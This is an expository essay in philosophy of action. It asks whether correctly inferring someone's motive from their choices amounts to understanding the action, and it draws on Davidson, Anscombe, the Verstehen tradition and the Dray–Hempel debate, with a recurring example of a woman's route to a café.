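# Whether inferring a motive from observed choices amounts to understanding an action

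## Actions, motives and three senses of understanding

A motive is what moves someone to act. People explain one another's conduct by naming motives, often after seeing only the conduct. Computer programs can now do something similar by inferring preferences that would explain a record of choices. People disagree about how much such an inference achieves when it is correct.

Ana buys a coffee on her way to work. Nine mornings out of ten, she passes a café near her flat and walks to a farther one. She may like the farther café's coffee better. She may be avoiding a former colleague who has breakfast in the near one. She may wrongly believe that the near café is shut at that hour, or she may have promised the owner of the farther café that she would keep coming. Or she may go there from habit, having started before the near café existed and never thought about it since. Someone watching her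 would see the same thing in all five cases.

### The vocabulary of action

Ana's walk is an action, which in philosophy usually means something a person does intentionally, as opposed to a movement that happens to the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm rises when someone tickles them, though the sleeper has not raised it.

A single movement can fit many descriptions, and a person may intend it under only some of them. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with three descriptions. The man flips the switch and turns on the light intentionally, but he alerts the burglar without meaning to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the older case of Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally strikes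 a man and unintentionally strikes his father. Ana's walk is likewise a walk to the farther café, a walk past the near one and, if the near café's owner is offended, a snub, though she need not intend it as one.

Anyone who infers a motive from choices must first describe those choices, and the description affects where they look for the motive. Suppose two observers watch the same woman walk to a café. One who writes down "chose café B over café A" will look for some difference between the cafés, while one who writes down "stayed out of the room where her former colleague was sitting" will look at her relationship with that colleague.

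An intention is what the agent is aiming at in acting. Ana's intention hardly varies across the five stories, but her motive does. In each story she means to get a coffee at the farther café, and in one she also means to keep out of somebody's way. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, treats motive as the wider notion of the two. Ana's case supports this, since embarrassment over an old quarrel may move her without being anything she aims at. Some writers draw the line more sharply. Guver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, describes a "Separation Thesis" on which an intention is a consciously chosen purpose and a motive is an emotion or character trait that gives rise to it, much as a cause gives rise to its effect. Ordinary speech is looser, since "She goes there for the coffee" states both a motive and a purpose.

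Intending also differs from wanting. A person may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet not act until he intends to go. Ana might want to try the near café again for months without ever deciding to.

A reason for action is a consideration in the light of which someone acts. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, describes it as something that favours the action in the agent's eyes, and argues that such reasons are not states of the agent's mind. Her example is watering plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. The gardener must be aware of this fact and have a suitable goal, such as saving water, but the reason for waiting until dusk is the fact itself. Similarly, Ana's reason may be that the coffee is better, or that she gave her word.

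Of the five stories, the ones about belief and habit fit this pattern less easily. If Ana wrongly believes the near café is shut, "because it is shut" cannot explain her walk. The explanation has to mention her belief. The habit story illustrates another distinction Alvarez draws, between the agent's own reason for acting and a reason that explains the action. "Because she has always gone there" may explain Ana's walk, although she has never considered it a reason to go.

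A preference is one agent's ranking of options. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether it is a state of mind or a pattern in what the agent chooses. If it is only the pattern of Ana's choices on these ten mornings, she prefers the farther café in all five stories, because the pattern is the same in each. If it is a state of mind, her preference may differ from story to story. In the story where she thinks the near café is shut, she might like it much better than the one she walks to. The stories also differ in what would change her route.

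| Why Ana walks on | What she could give as her reason | A change that would probably send her to the near café |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | The farther café has better coffee | The near café buys better beans |
| Avoidance | Her former colleague has breakfast in the near café | The colleague moves away |
| False belief | "The near café is shut" | Someone tells her that it is open |
| Promise | She gave the owner her word | The owner releases her from it |
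| Habit | Possibly nothing | Roadworks close her usual route |

### Predicting the walk, knowing its cause, seeing its point

A person who claims to understand why Ana walks on may mean any of three things. Predictive understanding is being able to say what she will do, including in new situations. Causal understanding is knowing what produced the walk and what would have changed it. Understanding the point is seeing what made the walk worth taking from her point of view. A close friend may have all three, which is perhaps why we use one word for them, but each can occur without the others.

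Suppose the truth is that Ana is avoiding her former colleague. The man who runs the newspaper kiosk on the corner has watched her for a year. He has noticed that the tenth morning, when she does use the near café, is always a Friday with a green van parked outside, and he bets correctly on Fridays still to come, in snow or during a transport strike. The van is there to collect the colleague early for a fortnightly trip. Of the colleague the kiosk keeper knows nothing, so he cannot say what keeps Ana out on the other nine mornings or what she gains by the longer walk. He predicts her well and has neither the cause nor the point. (He would also be lost if the firm bought a red van.)

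Suppose that on one of those Fridays Ana walks on to the farther café after all. In one sense, her flatmate knows why. Ana had said she was going to the near café, but then the phone rang and she changed her plan. Without the call, she would have gone to the near one. Her flatmate did not hear what the caller said. He knows what caused that morning's walk and what would have prevented it, but he doesn't know why the call made the farther café worth the trouble, or whether another call would have the same effect.

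According to Ana's sister, the farther café nearly closed last winter, Ana told the owner she would keep coming, and Ana takes her word seriously. The sister therefore sees why the walk is worth making from Ana's point of view. But she does not know whether Ana passes the nearer café because of the promise, since Ana may be acting only out of habit. She also does not know how Ana weighs the promise against rain or a late start, so she cannot say what Ana will do tomorrow.

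The sister's case is the most contentious of these. Davidson held that a reason in favor of an action explains it only if it also caused the agent to act. On this view, the sister sees *a* point in the walk but does not yet understand why Ana took it. According to a long tradition, though, seeing things from the agent's side is a different kind of understanding from any we have of nature.

The feeling of having understood does not count as understanding in any of these senses. An account of Ana may feel right and still be false. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel was wary of the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can leave people satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts how later writers responded by distinguishing the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary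 nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

### Whether a correct explanation is enough

But suppose the account is true, and an observer knows that Ana walks on because she is avoiding a former colleague. Is knowing this enough to understand why she walks on? Philosophers have debated the general question mostly with examples such as rust and tides, but their arguments also apply to Ana.

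One answer goes back at least to Aristotle. As Grimm describes it in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, a person who knows that the coffee spilled comes to understand why it spilled by learning the cause. Kareem Khalifa, a philosopher of science, defends a related modern view, that to understand why something happened is to know a correct explanation of it. He thinks that if we had good theories of explanation and knowledge, we wouldn't need a separate theory of understanding.

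Bradford Skow gives a counterexample to views of this kind. Someone may know why a piece of litmus paper turned red (it had been in acid) without understanding why, because they have no idea how acid turns it red. In *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, Skow (2018) mainly argues against judging theories of explanation by whether they deliver understanding, but he relies on the premise that knowing the answer to a why-question is not sufficient for understanding why. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Hannon describes a similar case from Duncan Pritchard. A father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard thinks he clearly does not understand why it burned down.

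Stephen Grimm replies that this asks too much. A cook who knows that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions understands why they are watering, even if she knows nothing about the mechanism. If understanding required knowing the mechanism, we would lack most of our everyday understanding. Paulina Sliwa takes the milder view that such cases involve some understanding, though perhaps not much.

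The onion case differs from the litmus case because most cooks know much more than the bare sentence "because I am chopping onions". They know that the watering stops when they step away, and that carrots do not have the same effect. Skow's man with the litmus paper may know only his one sentence. Grimm's own account suggests why this difference should matter. In *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue*, Grimm (2017) imagines an eight-year-old who sees a helium balloon rise for the first time. She wonders whether it rose because of its colour, the time of day or the person who let it go, and by watching further she rules these out and settles on the gas. Grimm says she then has some understanding, because she can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. She knows, for example, that a red balloon would also have risen but an empty one would not. Her understanding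 deepens when she later learns that helium is lighter than the surrounding air, because she can then answer more such questions, including whether hydrogen would also make the balloon rise.

By that measure, knowing Ana's motive gives an observer some understanding, but perhaps not much. An observer who knows only that she is avoiding a colleague can fill in one row of the table above. One who also knows that she is avoiding him because she owes him money, and not because a love affair ended badly, can answer further questions, such as whether she would go in the day after repaying him.

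The two camps still disagree about what the additional thing is. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, agrees with Khalifa that scientific understanding always requires a correct explanation, but holds that a person must grasp the explanation, and that grasping is more than knowing. Alison Hills emphasizes ability. Someone might accept on another's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet barely see how the two claims are connected. To understand, she must be able to draw inferences from the connection. Khalifa grants that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists use the same ones whenever they test explanations and reject the bad ones. This dispute makes little difference to judging an inference about Ana. Whether the additional thing is further knowledge or a skill, an observer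 who can only repeat "she is avoiding him" understands less than one who can reason from it.

An observer may also not need to have learned the motive reliably. Suppose a false rumour about Ana has spread through the building, and the observer happens to ask the one neighbour who knows the truth. Pritchard and Hills would say that the observer can understand why Ana walks on, even though this kind of luck rules out knowledge. If so, understanding is not just knowing an explanation. The experimental evidence that Hannon reviews goes against them. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo asked people to judge a visitor, Becky, who sees a chestnut explode as a blacksmith's hammer hits it. Normally the heat of the anvil bursts the chestnuts just before the blow lands, but this time the smith's timing is off and the hammer bursts the chestnut, so Becky is right about the cause by luck. Participants rated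 either her knowledge or her understanding, and the ratings did not differ significantly in this version or in three others. This gives some support to Khalifa's side, though it measures how people apply two words.

These arguments all begin with someone who already has the correct explanation. An observer of Ana has to infer it from her choices on ten mornings, and may learn only her motive. If the observer correctly infers that she is avoiding a former colleague, has the observer gained the ability to predict her choices on mornings unlike those ten, knowledge of what produces the walk, or a view of what makes the walk worth taking for her?

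## The argument that a motive explains an action by causing it

An observer can learn from Ana's motive what produces her walk only if the motive is among the things that produce it. Alvarez notes in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* that philosophers since Descartes had mostly thought of voluntary action as movement that something in the mind brings about. By the 1950s, though, many philosophers of action had come to believe that reasons don't cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, illustrates how far they took this view with the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". They thought Gilbert's decision explains his kneeling, but not as a cause of it.

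### Motives as dispositions and as interpretations

Gilbert Ryle's version of this view, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), rests on a comparison with glass. Someone may explain a broken window by mentioning the stone that hit it. Someone else may say that the glass was brittle, which means roughly that it would shatter if anything hit it and doesn't describe a second event. Ryle thought that motives explain actions in the way brittleness explains the breakage. For Ryle, to say that a man boasted to a stranger out of vanity is to say that he does whatever he thinks will win admiration and envy when he sees a chance, and that the stranger gave him one. It is not to say that he first felt a pang of vanity, which then made him boast.

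If Ana's motive is a tendency, every walk is a sample of it, and an observer might be able to identify it after ten mornings. But the same walks are samples of several tendencies, including a taste for good coffee and a dislike of meeting the colleague. A man may also boast from vanity only once in his life. The example of brittleness is a poor argument against causes. Davidson later pointed out that people often cite standing conditions as causes, as when they say that a plate broke because it had a crack.

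Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. According to Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, the question doesn't apply if the agent can honestly say "I didn't know I was doing that", as Ana could if someone asked why she was snubbing the owner of the near café. It also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk of the body as someone falls asleep, or where the only answer gives evidence or a mere cause. It does apply when the answer is "for no particular reason", just as the question of how much money is in someone's pocket applies even when the answer is "none".

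Anscombe used the term "mental cause" for one sort of mere cause, which is what someone would describe if asked what led up to their action. It might be something they saw, heard or felt, or an image that came into their mind. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a mental cause. Suppose Ana glimpses a grey coat through the window of the near café and walks on. The glimpse is a mental cause of her walking on, but someone who knew only about the coat would not know what she had against the man wearing it.

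Anscombe thought motives were different, and she distinguished three kinds. Backward-looking motives, such as revenge, gratitude and remorse, refer to something that has already happened, as in "I killed him because he killed my brother." Someone who gives an interpretative motive, such as friendship or love of truth, is asking the listener to see the action in a certain light. Forward-looking motives are further intentions, things the agent hopes to bring about. Ana's promise to the café owner last winter is a backward-looking motive for her walk, the better coffee is a forward-looking one, and a friend who attributed the walk to loyalty would be giving an interpretative one.

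Backward-looking motives are the hardest to tell from mental causes, because in both cases something happened first and the person then acted. Anscombe distinguished them by arguing that the motives involve ideas of good and harm. Someone avenging a killing thinks of it as bad and of his own act as doing harm in return. A person can knock over a cup when startled without any such thought. She granted that the distinction is unclear in cases such as "I put it down because he told me to".

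Readers disagree about how much Anscombe was denying. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, observes that parts of her argument show only that some reasons are not mental causes in her narrow sense. A desire for apples may get someone out of a chair without being an event in their stream of consciousness, and it could still be a less noticeable kind of cause. Singh takes her to reject causes altogether. Her own summary of section 12 favours Singh's reading, since she writes there that a motive "is not a cause at all". People do say that love of truth caused a man to speak up, but Anscombe took this to mean that he spoke up *in that* he loved the truth, so the motive is part of what his action was rather than something that came before it and produced it.

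### Davidson's argument from "because"

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action and makes sense of it from the agent's point of view, but he thought this account was incomplete.

Davidson's argument begins with what he called a primary reason, a pair made up of a favourable attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that this action, under some description, has that property. The attitude may be a lifelong principle, a sense of duty or a passing whim. Ana wants good coffee and believes that going to the farther café is a way to get it. She also wants to avoid her former colleague and believes that walking past the near café will let her do so. Each pair shows that, from her point of view, there was something to be said for the walk. Davidson called this a thin sort of justification, because it does not require the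 belief to be true or the wish to be decent.

A person can have a desire and a belief that together justify an action, and perform that action, but do it for some other reason. In Davidson's example, a man exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise would help. All of this could be true even if he exercised only to keep a friend company. Saying that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight therefore says more than that he exercised *and* wanted to lose weight. The justification cannot account for the difference, since it is the same whether he exercised to lose weight or to keep his friend company.

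The philosopher A. I. Melden looked to an action's setting to explain it. In his example, a driver raises his arm to signal a turn because he is coming to a turn, knows that he ought to signal, and knows how. Davidson replied that this shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm. He may have raised it to wave at someone. We already understand how a thing can explain an event by causing it. Davidson concluded that unless somebody can offer another account of "because", we should take the primary reason for an action to be its cause.

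This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, treats it as a challenge that a rival could meet rather than as a proof.

Suppose Ana likes the farther café's coffee and also wants to avoid her colleague. Either motive would make sense of her walk there, and a complete list of her likes, dislikes and beliefs would include both. But if she goes only to avoid him, it is false that she goes because the coffee is better, even though she thinks it is. For a causalist, the correct explanation depends on whether one motive or both caused the walk.

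Identifying the reason an agent acted on does not explain why the agent acted on that reason rather than another. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that a causalist can explain this only by saying that some reasons are motivationally stronger than others. An opponent of causalism can say that too. If strength is the explanation, Davidson's advantage depends on whether causalists can give a better account of strength than their opponents, and he does not attempt one in his 1963 argument.

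### Causes without laws

One older objection to causalism, made by Melden, was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a reason is logically connected to the action it explains. Davidson answered that this connection holds between descriptions of the events, and that the events themselves can be cause and effect however they are described. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but it still describes one event causing another.

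A more serious objection was that causes imply laws, yet if one person gives way to a threat, nothing follows about what the next person will do. Davidson conceded that generalizations about reasons and actions cannot be sharpened into laws that yield accurate predictions. The consideration everyone later calls *the* reason was one among many when the agent acted, and a theory that predicted the action would have to weigh them all. But we can know a cause without knowing a law. Someone who sees a rock go through a window knows why the window broke, even if they cannot say which blows break which windows. Davidson held that some law must cover the case, but that it may be a law of physics or neurology that does not use words like "wanted". He differed on this from Carl Hempel, an earlier defender of the causal view.

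If Davidson is right, it is not odd that the flatmate knew a phone call had caused one of Ana's walks but could not predict the next one.

Alvarez points out that one can hold that reasons explain actions causally without holding that reasons are mental states that cause bodily movements. Some causalists take this position. They can agree with her that the gardener's reason for watering at dusk is a fact about water, and add that this fact was relevant to what the gardener did.

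### The climber who loses his grip

Davidson himself raised the best-known difficulty for causalism in his later essay "Freedom to Act". A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They would have justified letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call such routes from reason to movement deviant causal chains.

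Some causal chains go astray outside the body. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that a killing is intentional only if events follow at least roughly the course the killer had reasoned out. The pigs were no part of this man's reasoning, so the proposal might exclude his case. It helps much less with the climber, because his hold loosened and rid him of the weight just as he had pictured. Adding that the want and the belief must first make him want to loosen his hold doesn't help either, because that new want could also unnerve him. The reason has to cause the action *in the right way*. When Davidson wrote the 1963 paper, he believed he could say what the right way was without circularity, but he later despaired of doing so.

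Because the climber has the cause without the intentional action, causalists can no longer define acting for a reason by listing an attitude, a belief, a movement and the causal links between them. The case does not refute the claim that people who act for reasons are moved by them. Refuting that would require a case in which someone acts for a reason without being moved by it.

The loss also matters to anyone studying a particular person. Suppose one morning Ana resolves to go into the near café and face her former colleague. At the corner, her wish to avoid him makes her so flustered that she walks past the door without noticing it. The wish caused her to pass the café, and it would have justified passing it. But an observer who traced every step from the wish to her walking past would still be wrong to report that she did so in order to avoid him.

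According to Singh, Anscombe thought the difficulty was fatal to causalism. In her view, causalists go wrong at the start by taking an event and looking for an extra feature, such as the right kind of cause, that would make it an action.

### Telling reasons apart without causes

That criticism does not answer Davidson's challenge to explain what distinguishes the reason someone acted on from reasons they had but did not act on. Kietzmann finds two answers in the earlier tradition and thinks they complement each other.

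The first is Anscombe's. People normally know what they are doing, and why, without having to infer it from watching themselves. She called this practical knowledge. On Kietzmann's reading, the reason for which Ana acts is the one that is part of her practical knowledge of the walk, and any others are reasons she merely has. This seems to deal with the climber, who would say that the rope slipped, not that he was letting go in order to be safe.

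Davidson objected to the claim that acting intentionally requires practical knowledge of what one is doing. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if he is producing ten legible copies, he is doing so intentionally. Kietzmann borrows Michael Thompson's reply that a person can be doing something, and know it, while the outcome is still open, so long as he can improve on the attempt or try again. If the tenth copy is faint, the man can go over it. The example supports Davidson's objection only if the man has a single chance, and Kietzmann thinks it odd to build a theory of action on such cases.

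Self-deception is harder to deal with. Kietzmann describes Adrian, who sincerely believes that he gives money to his friend Betty to help her, when his real motive is to look generous. His practical knowledge, if it counts as knowledge, contains the wrong reason. Speaks sees no way for Anscombe's account of intentional action to handle such cases. A causalist can describe the case simply by saying that the wish to look generous, not the wish to help, caused Adrian to give the money.

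The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright offered the second answer in his later work. He held that the reason for which someone acted is the one that fits best with the situation and with everything else about that person, including how they understand themselves. Asking the person is usually the quickest way to find it. If their answer clashes with their character and other actions, an outsider may fairly doubt it and may eventually persuade them to agree. On von Wright's view, if Adrian were persuaded in this way, he would be connecting his action with his motives in a new way, not discovering a causal link that had existed all along. This is difficult to accept, because Adrian's vanity seems to have influenced him on the day he paid, whether or not he ever recognizes it.

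Kietzmann's main argument for von Wright is that people decide which of two motives explains an action by asking which makes the more coherent story. They don't look for a cause as they would after a bridge collapse. A causalist can call the motive the cause only after they have settled on it. Kietzmann finds the same order in Davidson's own theory of how we interpret other people. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, had already complained that calling reasons causes doesn't explain how we determine which reasons we act on.

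In *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, D'Oro uses the example of Maria, who cycles to work, to show how far a person's other choices can help identify a motive. Cycling would both help Maria lose weight and spare the environment. If she belongs to the Green Party, recycles diligently and switches everything off at night, the environment is the better guess. If she also wants to lose weight, one can ask whether she would still cycle if she were naturally thin. D'Oro's anti-causalist treats this question as part of giving reasons, but it looks very like a question about causes, because it is about whether her cycling depends on her wish to be thinner.

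D'Oro gives the causalist a strong example. At the end of the Battle of Trafalgar, Nelson went on deck in full uniform, his medals shining, and was shot. Historians have suggested that he wanted a glorious death, that he could not face the scandal at home, or that he was merely reckless. Suppose instead that his memory failed for a moment and he thought he was going for a stroll in the park, but no evidence of this survives. There would still have been a reason why he went on deck, and the story that best fits the evidence would be false. The anti-causalist answers that a good explanation of action doesn't have to match a hidden psychological process, and accepts that a person's reasons may sometimes be indeterminate.

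Most readers will probably side with the causalist about Nelson. Kietzmann and Hutto are right that "it was the cause" does not help someone find out which motive was at work. But that is a point about evidence, and Davidson's claim was about what the evidence is evidence *for*. Speaks makes a similar complaint about another passage in Anscombe, and compares the way physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, although electrons do not consist of blips.

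*Action Explanation and Its Presuppositions* takes a position between the two camps. It holds that someone who asks for a person's reason presupposes that the person's attitudes caused the action, but that this causal link is not what explains it. When Ana's flatmate asks why she walks so far for coffee and hears that her old colleague sits in the near café, he takes it for granted that this is what moves her, and he learns what she sees in going elsewhere. Alvarez mentions a similar argument about belief. "Because she's my sister" explains why someone helped, and although the helper must have known that the woman was her sister, that knowledge may be a condition of the explanation rather than part of it. The position captures what people usually want to know when they ask "Why?", but it gives causalists nearly everything they need, because the explanation fails if the presupposition is false.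 If Ana in fact walks on from habit, her flatmate has heard a true fact about the colleague that doesn't explain why she does.

### An observer who has only the choices

On Davidson's view, someone who knows only where Ana buys her coffee is poorly placed to explain her walks, because the walks alone do not show which of her wishes caused them. A change of circumstances would help only to a degree. Suppose the colleague goes away for a fortnight and Ana keeps walking to the farther café. The coffee, or habit, is then enough to take her there, but it may not be what took her there before he left. Her wish to avoid him may have been the only cause of those earlier walks, even if she also liked the coffee. If she had switched to the near café as soon as he left, the observer would have learned much more.

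For Anscombe, this observer lacks Ana's own answer, which Ana can usually give without the evidence the observer has to rely on. Davidson agreed that people do not normally infer their own reasons, but he thought they can be mistaken about them. In his example, someone has two motives for poisoning a man, to spare him pain and to be rid of him, and may be wrong about which one led to the poisoning. Asking Ana would therefore help the observer, but it would not settle why she acted.

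Von Wright and D'Oro would have the observer learn more about Ana's life: what she says about the colleague, whether she also avoids him elsewhere, how much she cares about coffee on holiday. Some of these facts are further choices, so a longer and more varied record of her choices could in principle bring the observer much closer to identifying her reason. If all the facts still fitted the coffee and the colleague equally well, D'Oro's anti-causalist could accept that there is no answer to which is Ana's reason. Davidson would say that one or both of them moved her, and that the observer does not know which.

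## The argument that understanding requires seeing the point of an action

Davidson and Anscombe disagreed about causes, but both thought that someone who gives a reason shows what the agent saw in the action. An older tradition in philosophy and sociology holds that we can have this kind of understanding only of people. Writers in English often call it the *Verstehen* tradition, after the German word for understanding. The rough idea, according to the introduction to Stephen Grimm's edited collection *Varieties of understanding*, is that we can explain an eclipse but, properly speaking, can understand only human beings. An astronomer who works out an eclipse from the orbits of the earth and the moon has left nothing out, because the moon isn't trying to do anything. Someone who predicts Ana's walks and knows what produces them may still have left out what she sees in them.

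### Reconstructing a perspective

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) held that history and the other human sciences deal with lived experience, which for him included feelings and acts of will as well as beliefs. According to Frederick Beiser's summary of his view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we understand an episode in someone's life only when we see how it helps to realize their basic values. By this standard, when Ana's sister learns about the promise to the café owner, she has only begun to understand what Ana did. She would also have to see why keeping promises matters so much to Ana, perhaps because their father seldom kept his.

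The philosopher R. G. Collingwood distinguished the outside of an event from its inside. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside was that he and some soldiers crossed a river on a certain date, and the inside was that he defied the law of the Republic. Collingwood thought that historians recover the inside by "re-enacting" the agent's thought, which involves thinking more than feeling. A historian reading an emperor's edict has to picture the situation the emperor faced, consider the possible responses, and see for himself the reasons for choosing this one. Collingwood added that a historian who has done this does not then need to look for a cause, because in knowing what happened he already knows why.

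This last step is hard to accept. A historian might rethink an excellent argument for an edict that the emperor had signed without reading.

### Weber's two requirements

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the sociologist Max Weber defined a motive as a complex of meaning that seems to the agent, or to an observer, an adequate ground for the conduct. We can see at a glance that a man is chopping wood. To understand why, we have to place the chopping in a wider complex of meaning. He may be earning a wage, stocking up on fuel, exercising or working off his anger.

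Weber required two things of an interpretation. The proposed motive has to fit the conduct in a way that makes sense to us, and experience has to show some probability that conduct like this follows from a motive like that. Weber considered even an obvious interpretation only a plausible hypothesis until it meets the second requirement, because people hide their motives even from themselves, acts that look alike can have different motives, and a person with conflicting motives may not know which is stronger until he acts. He also held that a regularity nobody can make sense of remains only a statistic, even if its probability is known exactly.

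The newspaper seller knows that Ana regularly uses the near café when the green van is outside, but not the meaning of her choice. Ana's sister can give it a meaning, the promise, but to satisfy Weber she would also have to find out whether Ana generally keeps promises that cause her some trouble. For events with nothing to compare them to, Weber allowed an imaginary experiment, which he admitted was uncertain, in which the historian removes one motive from the story and asks what would probably have happened. Even if Ana generally keeps such promises, that would not settle Davidson's question of whether she acted because of this one.

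### Abel's objection

The American sociologist Theodore Abel tried to specify what people do when they understand someone in this way. In "The Operation Called *Verstehen*" (1948), he described seeing a neighbour get up from his desk on a cold spring day, chop some wood and light a fire. Abel concluded that the man had felt chilly and wanted to get warm. In his analysis, he had supposed that the drop in temperature made his neighbour feel cold, taken the fire as a way of getting warm, and connected the two with a rule from his own experience, that people who feel cold look for warmth. He gave the same analysis of the statistical finding that fewer couples in a farming district marry after a bad harvest. We feel that we understand this when we imagine farmers who are worried about money and reluctant to take on new commitments.

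Abel argued that this feeling shows only that a connection is possible. The observer already had the rule, so the operation adds nothing to what we know about people. It also does not test whether the rule applies to the case; the neighbour might have been burning letters. Abel thought the operation was useful only for making unfamiliar behaviour less disturbing and for supplying hunches that other methods could test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further doubts from critics of his time. People easily project their own concerns onto others, a danger that experiments have since confirmed. People also often live through events that they cannot explain, so it is unclear why imagining somebody else's experience should explain it.

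Abel was right that finding a plausible motive does not prove an explanation. If marriages had risen after bad harvests, we could have explained that just as satisfyingly by saying that struggling farmers married because they needed help with the work. We cannot use a method that explains either result to predict which one will occur. Weber would hardly have objected, since he had already called an untested interpretation a hypothesis.

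But Abel treated *Verstehen* only as a way of finding out a person's motive, and it may also be part of our understanding once we know the motive. Suppose the neighbour confirms that he was cold. A visitor from a species that never feels cold could learn that people light fires when the temperature falls, and could predict fires as well as Abel, but Abel would also see why being cold is a reason to light one. His argument leaves open whether seeing this is part of the explanation.

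### Dray against Hempel

William Dray, a Canadian philosopher of history, argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that understanding an action requires seeing its point. He took one example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan. In 1688, Louis XIV of France withdrew his military pressure from Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. The withdrawal proved a serious mistake. Trevelyan explained that Louis had expected the invasion to start a long civil war, which would keep his rivals busy while he pursued his plans on the Continent.

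Dray thought that this explains the withdrawal by showing that it was the thing to do, given what Louis wanted and believed. He held that the explanation relies on what he called a principle of action, of the form "in a situation of this kind, the thing to do is this", rather than on a law that kings in such a position withdraw their armies. A king who did something else would be a counterexample to the law but would not refute the principle, because he might have acted foolishly.

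Carl Hempel replied that Dray had given grounds for believing that it would have been rational for Louis to withdraw, but none for believing that he did withdraw, since people often fail to do the sensible thing. *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes* (Stueber 2019) sets out the two further premises that Hempel thought a complete explanation needs. One is that the agent was rational, and Hempel regarded rationality as a disposition that observers can test for. The other is an empirical generalization that any rational agent in that type of situation will do what this agent did.

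Hempel is right that showing an action was sensible doesn't show why the agent did it, and Davidson's argument about causes relied on the same point. If a letter showed that Louis had moved his troops because of a quarrel with one of his generals, Trevelyan's explanation would be false, however sensible the withdrawal was.

Hempel's remedy is weaker, because it is rarely true that *any* rational agent would do the same thing. A sensible king in 1688 probably had several reasonable options, and Ana could rationally put up with her former colleague and use the nearer café. Davidson added that the premise about rationality carries little information, because we already assume that people are largely rational when we credit them with beliefs and desires. In his view, we learn a lot about President Ford from an explanation of something he did, but almost nothing about people in general.

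An example of Stueber's shows how little the premise that an agent is rational adds to an explanation. Peter goes to the shop because he wants ice cream. On another day he goes into his garden because he wants to count every fallen leaf. Both explanations cite a desire, and we can add to both that Peter is rational, but only the first makes sense as it stands. The second begins to make sense when we hear that Peter is a research biologist who wants to know how a plague of gypsy moths has affected the trees of Massachusetts. We then know what counting leaves would be good for, which is what Dray said an explanation should supply. Hempel was right that a rationale may have played no part in producing the action, but a law about rational agents cannot replace the rationale in an explanation.

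Dray's phrase "the thing to do" is too demanding. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom Johannes Roessler quotes, allows for mistakes like Louis's. On his account, the explanation shows that the agent would have had most reason to act as he did if things had been as he supposed. Even this is too strong, because people sometimes act on a reason without thinking it the best one available. Davidson required only that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. Roessler asks whether that implies that there really was, in some sense, something to be said for it, a question that matters most when the motive is bad.

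### Voting, praying and dropping slips into a box

Dray and Hempel took for granted what Louis had done and argued about why. The British philosopher Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that even saying what someone did may require the concepts of the people involved. A man who marks a paper and puts it in a box has voted only if he lives in a society with elections and has some idea of how his mark is connected with who will govern. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor added in 1971 that a raised hand can be a vote only where people distinguish free choices from forced ones. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we may have to connect a medieval knight's praying with ideas of honour, duty or salvation that differ from ours to know what he was doing.

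The agent's own idea of the situation also affects what he does. In the Mises Institute's *Conception and Understanding*, the economist Ludwig von Mises gives the example of a man whom somebody wants to cut with a knife. The man may lie still if he thinks the other person is a surgeon, but he will probably fight if he thinks he is facing a murderer.

Suppose an observer has no access to such ideas and records only movements and options. Every day she watches people enter a hall, take a red or blue slip and drop it into a box. After a few months she can predict who will take which colour. Her record would fit an election, a raffle, a collection of prayers for the living and the dead, or a count of who wants fish for dinner. It would be true in all four cases that a certain man prefers red to blue, but he would be doing something different in each.

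Even listing the options someone chose among requires a judgement about what people are doing. If a woman leaves without taking a slip, she may have abstained, forgotten, or had no right to take one, and only someone who knows the practice can say whether leaving was one of her choices. Likewise, nothing in the movement of Ana's legs makes her walk to the farther café the keeping of a promise. An observer who had never heard of promises might notice that these walks began last winter, but he could not infer her motive correctly, because it would not be among the explanations he was comparing.

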